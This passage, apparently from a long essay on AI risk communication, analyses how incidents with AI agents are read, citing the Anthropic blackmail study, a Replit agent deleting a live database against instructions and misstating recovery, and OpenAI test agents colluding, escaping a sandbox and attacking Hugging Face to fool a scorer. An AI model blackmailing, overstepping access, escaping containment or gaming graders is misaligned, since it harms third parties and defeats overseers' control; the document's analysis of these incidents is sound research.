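Even so, a personal stake can't be the whole explanation. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them have retired. People without children ranked the children messages second. They may have been thinking of relatives, or simply have cared about other people. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. They argue that the danger didn't feel remote to many viewers, who had lived through the Second World War and seen pictures of Hiroshima.

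Fear-appeal research suggests another explanation, which the message test did not examine. Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they told people they could do something useful. Most people can think of a way to protect a child from a chatbot, but it is much harder to see what one person could do about a superintelligence. Making the message more frightening is unlikely to help, because in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones.

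### Concern about children and knowledge about agents

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public concern about jobs and children will eventually help reduce catastrophic risks. For example, anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to laws that require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more serious dangers. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental cause. They accept that the process is not automatic and could stop at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

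Even if the strategy works politically, it may teach people very little about autonomous agents. A mother who joins a campaign after reading about a teenager's suicide may learn a lot about companion chatbots. She could support a strict auditing law and still give an agent the passwords to all her family's accounts. The law might not help her either, because an auditor who looks for harmful conversations need not check whether an agent asks before deleting files. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment also suggests that a message mostly changes opinions about the subject it covers.

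Campaigners could reply that voters don't need to understand every danger a law prevents. People benefit from food inspections without knowing much about bacteria. This argument is good when applied to rules companies have to follow, but weaker for decisions users make themselves, such as whether an agent can spend money without asking, because nobody inspects those.

A personal message could be about agents from the start. Participants might list the accounts that an agent of their own could reach, then write a story in which it does something they did not authorise. They might discover hidden dependencies, as people did in the satellite experiment. But some participants in that experiment complained that their story described the disruption without explaining how the attack caused it or how better security could prevent it. In the science experiment, some participants became so absorbed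 in their own medical problem that they lost sight of funding policy. A story about an agent would therefore have to explain which permission allowed the mistake and how to remove that permission. It would also need a realistic estimate of how often such mistakes happen.

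## How incidents with autonomous AI agents are interpreted

News reports about incidents with AI agents rarely estimate how often they happen, so readers have to generalise from single cases. Three of the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 could produce similar headlines, but they arose in very different ways and support different conclusions. In one, researchers put models in an invented dilemma, and many of the models attempted blackmail. In another, an agent helping to build an app deleted a live database. In the third, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

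### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model's instructions included a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

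Anthropic had described a similar test a month earlier, which the BBC reported under the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The headline reads like a general rule about AI and doesn't mention that the only victim was a fictional character.

Critics call such tests contrived. Anthropic's researchers had closed off the gentler ways for the model to reach its goal, and had put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, which almost steered the model towards blackmail. They acknowledged both problems and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. They replied that such tests are meant to find dangerous behaviour before it does damage, and that companies are giving agents more and more access to sensitive information.

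The study also examined whether Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail because it recognised that it was being tested. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against that explanation, but what a model writes about its situation may not reflect how it chose its action.

The study is good evidence that many models could choose blackmail under these conditions. The 96% rate doesn't measure how often an office agent will blackmail someone, just as a crash test at 40 miles an hour doesn't measure how often people crash.

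### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Business Insider reported in a headline that the agent had wiped a company's "code base" and "lied about it". The agent had actually deleted a database, and nobody had shown that it knew its statement was false, as a lie requires. PC Gamer quoted the agent in a headline as saying "I panicked instead of thinking". The agent gave that explanation when Lemkin questioned it after the deletion, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

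The objection to the blackmail study doesn't apply here, because nobody designed this situation to make an agent fail. The case shows that an agent that can write to a live database can delete it, whatever its user has told it. Replit's head, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases. The public heard about the deletion because Lemkin described it to a large following online. The case can't show how common the problem was, because nobody counted the sessions in which Replit's agent followed instructions or the deletions that users never mentioned.

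### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could see the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was an internal service for downloading approved software.

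OpenAI's technical account of the incident, published in August, said that no model had solved 198 of the tasks and that some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave messages for one another through the software service, and later that they could use it to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, was also involved.

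Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test.

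The companies' own accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents in training leave messages for one another in the software service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the compromised service offline, makes repairs and restarts its tests |
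| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Reports of how long the attack lasted differ mainly because they start at different points. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. This period of about four and a half days includes preparations on other companies' services. It began on the evening of 8 July, California time, which fits OpenAI's date. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for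 about two and a half days, according to a longer extract posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Several news reports got the timing wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) put the two and a half days before the 17,600 actions, although the actions took place during that period. Hugging Face had contained the attack and announced it three days before the alert at OpenAI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* said that both companies had detected and stopped the breach simultaneously. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used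 them.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. OpenAI added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

### How the story changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an unknown attacker "bound by no usage policy" and said the case matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting. For five days, the obvious interpretation was that a criminal had misused AI agents to steal data. OpenAI's announcement changed the interpretation to one of agents exceeding their authority, although the events on Hugging Face's servers were the same.

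After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, some commentators compared the incident to science fiction. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, titled his first post about it *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader called the attack "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another corrected this to *Terminator 3*. OpenAI titled its announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which doesn't reveal that OpenAI's models had caused the incident.

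The account of the agents' motives changed too. In July both companies said that the agents had wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

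This makes the incident somewhat more worrying. A student who learns to deceive the examiner can cheat on every test, not only the one they stole the answers to. However, the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

An early report also gave a milder impression of what the agents understood. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, just completing a task". She quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had noticed that the agent only ever simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud services. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported instead, based on the transcripts, that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway to help the other agents cheat.

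### Other incidents that summer

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It looked through more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

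That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs, a rate that can't be calculated from the Replit case. But the figure counts only the incidents that Anthropic found, and it comes from hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often an agent that books travel or sorts email will exceed its permissions.

Fortune's headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), uses a metaphor that suits OpenAI's agents, which had to find a way past their restrictions. It suits Claude less well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models reached the internet because an outside testing environment was set up incorrectly. The same post mentions an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The cage metaphor does not fit that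 incident, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Four readings of the breach

Experts and officials largely agreed on what had happened at Hugging Face but disagreed about which facts mattered most, and therefore about what to do next.

| Reading | Facts it stresses | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Agents left their test environment and organised an attack that nobody had ordered | Developers cannot reliably direct or contain capable models | Better control before models become more powerful |
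| Poor containment | The sandbox was connected to another service | Careless testing | Test systems with no physical link to the internet |
| Cyber capability | Agents discovered unknown flaws and combined them | Hacking ability has outgrown the defences | Stronger safeguards, and better AI tools for defenders |
| Disclosure gap | OpenAI could choose whether to tell the public | Weak reporting laws | Compulsory reports of less severe incidents |

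Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, gave the first interpretation in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if they can't contain one this capable. The strongest evidence for his view is that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board took part in the main phase of the attack. On Uuk and colleagues' scale, the breach was probably a bounded loss of control, because it was serious but people could still end it.

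The main counterevidence is that these agents lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. But a company that runs a hundred times as many agents could still see as many attacks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, which she has audited, often have no internet connection. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy" with its tests. OpenAI's later report strengthened their case by showing that staff had seen warning signs for weeks and had restarted the tests the day before the agents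 got out again.

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. Cutting off their internet access would probably have prevented this breach, but most customers want agents that can use the internet.

For some people, the same evidence of carelessness calls for a different remedy, legal enforcement. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the breach a "foreseeable governance failure" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026). He pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the test, its goals and which safeguards to leave out, and he wanted legally enforceable standards. Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the law against computer hacking. He thought the breach would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

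In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". It concluded that security had to keep up with AI's growing abilities and that defenders needed advanced models too. It gave Hugging Face access to its own models. Hugging Face also wanted better tools for defenders, but preferred models that anyone can download. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used an open Chinese model. Each company proposed a remedy that suits its business, which is a reason to check its argument but not to reject it.

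Interpreting the breach as a matter of cyber capability can make the agents' hacking skill seem like the only problem, but OpenAI had told them to hack the test programs, not Hugging Face. By August OpenAI was paying more attention to this behaviour, which it described as misaligned. It found that earlier training had rewarded similar cheating, but it also called the incident an outlier that depended on an unusual combination of events.

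Critics of the blackmail study said it was artificial to give a model a goal and block every legitimate way to reach it. OpenAI accidentally did much the same thing when it gave agents a test that included 198 tasks no model had solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. This shows that real work can put agents in a position similar to the one in the study, though not that they will blackmail people.

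Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, worried more about what would have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet. He wrote that the version New York's legislature passed would have required OpenAI to report the breach, but that the final version, changed after lobbying by OpenAI and others, let companies hide such events. LawAI, a legal think tank, found it "far from clear" whether the state laws in California, New York and Illinois would require a report. Three of the four types of incident the laws cover involve actual harm, such as injury or more than $1 billion in damage. In California's law, the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' attempts to fool an automatic scorer count as deceiving OpenAI.

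A reporting law would not have stopped the agents, but it might have helped, because companies that heard about the problems in May and June could have checked their own tests before July.

### Whether a warning shot works

A *warning shot* is a limited incident that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Many people, including Bores and the California senator Scott Wiener, used the phrase for the Hugging Face breach. In a letter published by Wiener's office, Bores, Wiener and an Illinois legislator asked AI companies to agree on a framework for the pace of development.

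Campaigners disagree about whether such incidents change minds. Some argue that people learn from an incident only if they already know what it would show, can recognise it quickly and have some idea what to do next. Otherwise they will probably blame faulty software or a bad company, and soon get used to such news. Others think most people would understand the danger if they paid attention to it, so even a fairly harmless incident can change their minds.

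In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term *focusing event* for a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. He found that the political effect of such events depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them.

The response of OpenAI's own staff is some of the best evidence that people can pay attention to an incident without understanding its significance. On 27 June they investigated an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. When the service failed a week later, they repaired it and carried on. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Those leaders may have had no category for agents that organise themselves,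 or nobody may have passed on the details.

Anthropic's response fits the same theory. Its staff already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and they published their findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

Two days after the breach was announced, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. It would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models and would require them to report incidents within 15 days, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. Moran had already introduced a bill on incident reporting in late June, as Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes, so the breach gave him a new argument for an existing concern.

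Other politicians also used these incidents to support policies they already wanted, as Birkland's work would predict. Representative Jay Obernolte cited the breach as a reason to give more resources to the federal centre that tests AI models, and Representative Lori Trahan used the incidents at Anthropic to promote the oversight bill that she and Obernolte had written, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

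A kill switch would have done little about this breach, because OpenAI could already stop the test whenever it chose. In June its staff saw no need to stop it, and in July they didn't know for more than a week that the agents had got out. The part of the bill about reporting incidents is much more relevant to what happened.

On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, seven weeks after the company's announcement but only two days after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal security agencies more information, and that week Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence, as reported in Business Standard's *Senators from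 both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The timing suggests that the breach and the warnings together had more effect than the breach alone. Senators had a real event to investigate, and the warnings gave them a reason to treat it as more than a security problem. But the detailed reports on the breach had also come out two weeks earlier, and nobody can separate their effect from Coxon's. The public seems to have reacted less than Congress, since the polls that repeated a question showed little change.

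Lawmakers who respond quickly also have less evidence to work with. Lieu and Moran wrote the Kill Switch Act before anyone outside OpenAI had read the agents' reasoning, because the independent investigation didn't come out until 26 August, more than a month after the bill. METR now wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

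## Whether concrete cases improve judgement

Since July 2026, people warning about AI agents have been able to describe the Hugging Face breach instead of a forecast. To find out whether the story improves people's judgement of what agents are likely to do, researchers first have to define good judgement.

### Four tests

A person who judges a risk well gives probabilities that match how often events happen, can tell strong evidence from weak, understands what causes the harm, and picks a remedy that fits the cause.

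Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which reflects both calibration and the ability to tell risky occasions from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In this example, a firm runs an agent for ten weeks, and the agent takes an unauthorised action in two of them.

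| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% every week | (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |
| 20% every week | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 70% every week | (8 × 0.7² + 2 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 | 0.41 |
| 80% in the two bad weeks, 5% in the others | (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 | 0.01 |

The person who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated, but the last forecaster does much better by knowing which weeks are dangerous, perhaps because those are when staff give the agent new access. The complacent forecaster beats the alarmed one here, but the order would reverse if the agent overstepped in four weeks or more. Ten forecasts are far too few to rank anybody. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that even tournaments with 100 questions can fail to separate accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones.

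Researchers can measure accuracy more easily when published rates exist. In *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, 939 American adults read about side effects of Covid-19 vaccines, with the chances given in either words or numbers. The numbers brought estimates closer to the published risks. On average, people who read the words put the risk of fever at 41.4%, and people who read the numbers put it at 15.4%.

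A researcher could test whether people can tell strong evidence from weak by showing them Anthropic's blackmail study and a count of incidents from ordinary use, then asking how much they can learn from each about office agents. People would fail the test if they treated the 96% blackmail rate as a forecast or ignored the study because the company in it was fictional.

Understanding the cause of an incident means knowing what change would have prevented it. The agents at Hugging Face were investigating how their test was graded, so someone who thinks they were stealing customer data would look for the wrong warning signs. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) adds that OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but was not running them during the tests.

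A remedy fits if it would have prevented or limited the harm at a reasonable cost. People can get better at judging whether a remedy fits without becoming more worried. In *Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination*, explaining seasonality made the vaccine seem more effective but had no clear effect on how risky people thought influenza was.

### The missing experiment

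No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to concrete or abstract material about AI risk and then measured how accurate their judgement was. The main experiments on AI messages measured other things. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared personalised stories with expert ones on other subjects, and registered predictions about closeness and attitudes.

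Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, came somewhat closer. They divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer, and the other four read cards about the risks of language models. The cards were either general or specific to health, and came with or without an explanation of how the models produce these risks. Everyone then looked at five sample health conversations with a chatbot.

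The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on it. More confident people do not necessarily judge more accurately, and lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too much. Someone who rejects every answer from a chatbot avoids its mistakes but also loses its correct advice. Zhou and colleagues did not check people's decisions against correct answers, which they say is difficult for health questions.

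The best randomised evidence comes from outside AI. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on the day before Thanksgiving in 2020. Participants saw one of four presentations about catching Covid-19 at the holiday dinner: a personal story of a serious case, a bar graph, the graph with part of the story, or a series of pictures that explained step by step how the risk builds up. The analysis covered 532 people who planned to eat with somebody from outside their household.

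After adjusting for initial concern, people who read the story were about 8 points more concerned, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who saw only the graph. But the four groups gave similar estimates of the risk that at least one of ten guests had the virus. The story changed how people felt about the risk more than how large they thought it was. About four weeks later, the groups no longer differed reliably in concern.

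All four groups had received the same risk figure, so this mainly tested memory. Researchers could run a similar test on agents, using incident rates from a known set of tests. They could also borrow methods from education. *Approaches to Foster Transfer of Formal Principles* taught people a principle through two cases, a general statement, or a statement with a case, and then scored their answers to new problems immediately and after a delay.

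### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Focus groups have compared abstract warnings with a real incident, but only informally. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

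The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer sounded like implausible scaremongering.

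This is useful evidence about persuasion, but it can't show that the incident caused the difference. There was no control group, and the breach was in the news between the two rounds. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have disarmed people about to raise that objection. The published findings give no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large "sizable" was.

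Engagious also did not check what participants had learned. It summarized the message as saying that the model escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception, but the independent investigators later found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. Participants could easily have left with a vivid but partly mistaken idea of the cause.

More surprisingly, participants in the first round supported all six proposed policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They therefore didn't need the story to support the measures, and we can't tell from their support whether they were matching remedies to risks. Of the six, compulsory incident reports would clearly have been relevant to the breach. Stronger export controls on chips and more local control over data centres would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, although people may have other good reasons to want them.

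### An evening of argument

People can also change their estimates after hearing arguments, without a new incident. In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

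The survey asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median appears to have risen by 20 points, from 40–60% to 60–80%, because a few people near the middle crossed into the next range.

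The talk affected newcomers most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, but afterwards the people who knew more tended to give lower ones. If the experts were the better judges, the newcomers' estimates had moved further from the better ones. This reading is tentative because there were only ten experts and they assessed their own expertise.

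Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had gained clarity, but a good speaker can also make people more confident in a wrong answer, and the survey could not distinguish between the two. It also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The audience had chosen to come, and its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies.

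### Named risks and everyday scenarios

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them in computer or data science, between November 2024 and February 2025. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5, and also rated how risky ten uses of AI were. The named risks averaged 3.70 and the uses averaged 2.98. For example, privacy and data security scored 3.98, while a smart-home assistant that learned its owner's habits scored 3.14. This difference may seem to show that concrete material makes people less alert, but the descriptions of the uses did not name any danger.

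Yu and colleagues conclude that students know about risks in the abstract but fail to recognise them in practice. That may be true, but the two sets of questions were not equivalent. Someone can be very concerned about privacy in general and correctly think that one smart speaker adds little to the problem. The survey did not measure how risky the ten products were, so the lower ratings could be the more accurate ones. The study also did not randomly assign people to either kind of question.

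Students were most concerned about specific dangers that somebody had named for them. The vaguest item on the list, "general AI risks", scored 2.99, almost the same as the average scenario, so the results don't show that abstract risks worry people most, either.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reported better results with scenarios. It surveyed 960 Americans about ways generative AI can fail in different settings, and they named a wide range of risks. This may be because its scenarios drew attention to failures, while Yu and colleagues' scenarios described products. An account of an agent that books travel may therefore teach readers little about autonomy risk unless it also shows what could go wrong.

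### Learning from more than one case

Even a clear account of one failure may not help people recognise the next. Psychologists call the ability to use a lesson in a new situation *transfer*, and people are often bad at it because they remember a story's details but miss its structure. In 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People were more likely to find this answer if they had first compared two stories with the same kind of solution, such as one in which a general splits his army to attack a fortress along several roads, than if they had read only one story.

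*Can a relational mindset boost analogical retrieval?* sets out Dedre Gentner and colleagues' explanation that comparing two cases leads people to store both in terms of what they share, which makes them easier to recall when a new case has the same structure. A person who reads only about Replit may remember that a coding agent deleted a database. Someone who compares it with the Hugging Face breach may notice that in both cases people relied on a limit that nothing enforced. Replit's user had told the agent to stop but had not removed its access, and OpenAI's sandbox was connected to a service that led outside.

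Comparing cases can also lead people to see a pattern where it is absent. In *Comparison versus reminding*, participants studied proverbs and later had to identify new ones that expressed the same themes. Those who had compared proverbs recognised no more of the related ones than those who had practised recalling earlier examples, and they wrongly accepted almost twice as many unrelated ones. Readers who have compared two runaway agents might similarly mistake ordinary software faults for autonomous behaviour. A useful set of cases would probably include one where an agent tried to exceed its permissions and a control stopped it, and one where the operator had simply given a bad instruction.

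The order of the material may also matter. In 2005, Robert Goldstone and Ji Son taught students a scientific principle with a computer simulation of ants looking for food. Students were best at applying the principle to new situations when the simulation began with recognisable ants and later replaced them with plain dots. A writer could similarly tell the story of the deleted database, then state the rule that an agent can do whatever its access allows, and then ask readers to apply the rule to an agent that has their bank card.

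In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) had each student in a university class look through ten incidents, choose one, and work out who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. The students came away with a stronger sense of how large and severe the harms of AI are, and of the need for safe design and accountability. Those questions are good practice in finding a cause. But a database that collects only harms and near misses can't show how often AI works properly, so the students' new sense of scale may or may not be more accurate. The study also covered only one class and had no comparison group.

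*RiskLens* (2026) describes another way to see what people learn from incidents. Twenty-one AI practitioners drew how they assessed a product's risks, looked at past incidents, and then revised the drawing if their approach had changed. A drawing can show a change in reasoning that a rating of concern would not, but an expert would still have to judge whether the new reasoning was better.

People may also generalise too far from a single case. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. People thought worse of AI systems in general when the assistant was an AI with a name, but they did not think worse of humans in general when it was a human with the same name.

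People judge other AIs by one AI's bad behaviour more readily than they judge other people by one person's. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it is sometimes reasonable. Thousands of agents can run on copies of one model, so bad behaviour by one is much better evidence about the others than one employee's behaviour is about other people. It is poor evidence about a spam filter, which has little in common with those agents, so judging well depends on knowing which systems are similar enough to the one that failed.

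Seeing concrete failures can even make people's judgement less accurate. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. After the system gave some wrong answers with high confidence, they overreacted, betting less and becoming worse at telling when it was right.

### From one case to a probability

Forecasters guard against this by starting with a *reference class*, a group of similar cases with known outcomes. Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that expected to finish a school textbook in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. The team knew a lot about its own project but had not thought to ask about similar projects.

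A forecast about agents depends heavily on which reference class a person chooses, since the rate in Anthropic's hacking tests is a poor guide to the rate among agents that sort email. Once a forecaster has a starting probability, or *prior*, Bayes' rule shows how far a new case should change it.

Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a company's agents will regularly look for a way around any restriction that blocks them. Suppose also that one test of the agents has a 30% chance of producing an incident if this worry is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Among 1,000 such companies, the worry would be right for 100, and 30 of those would have an incident. It would be wrong for 900, and 90 of those would have one. The worry would therefore be right for 30 of the 120 companies with an incident, so an incident raises its probability from 10% to 25%.

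The incident has raised the probability that the worry is right from 10% to 25%, so ignoring the incident would be a mistake. But the worry is still three times as likely to be wrong as right, so it shouldn't be treated as proved.

This calculation assumes that the company ran one test and would have reported the result either way. If the company instead runs 20 tests and the public hears only that at least one produced an incident, the news is much weaker evidence. At least one incident is almost certain if the worry is right, but there is also an 88% chance of one if the worry is wrong. The news is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely if the worry is right as if it is wrong, and the probability that the worry is right rises from 10% to 11%.

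The full count would be far more informative. If six of the 20 tests produced incidents, the probability should rise to about 71%. If only two did, it should fall to about 1%, because if the worry were justified, the agents would probably have caused more incidents. Both results could produce the same headline about an agent that broke its rules. Three articles about one breach are also still one piece of evidence, but a reader who updated on each separately would go from 10% to 75%.

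People do respond to selected cases in this way. *Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy* describes an experiment in which Cornelia Betsch and colleagues told participants how often an invented vaccine caused side effects, then showed them ten personal stories. People were less willing to have the vaccine when more of the stories reported side effects, even though they had already been told the overall rate. According to *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, the number of stories reporting side effects explained about 12% of the variation in how risky the vaccine seemed.

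*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports similar effects on medical decisions. Patients who read mostly negative accounts of an operation were less likely to choose it than patients who read a balanced set. In one vaccination study, stories raised perceived risk more when they were highly emotional, but not when they were richly detailed. News about AI agents is also weighted toward negative cases, because an agent doing what its operator asked is not newsworthy.

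### What present cases establish

The strength of a case as evidence also depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that agents can attack systems nobody told them to attack. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because people who reject that prediction can also expect persistent agents to break out of a poorly isolated test environment.

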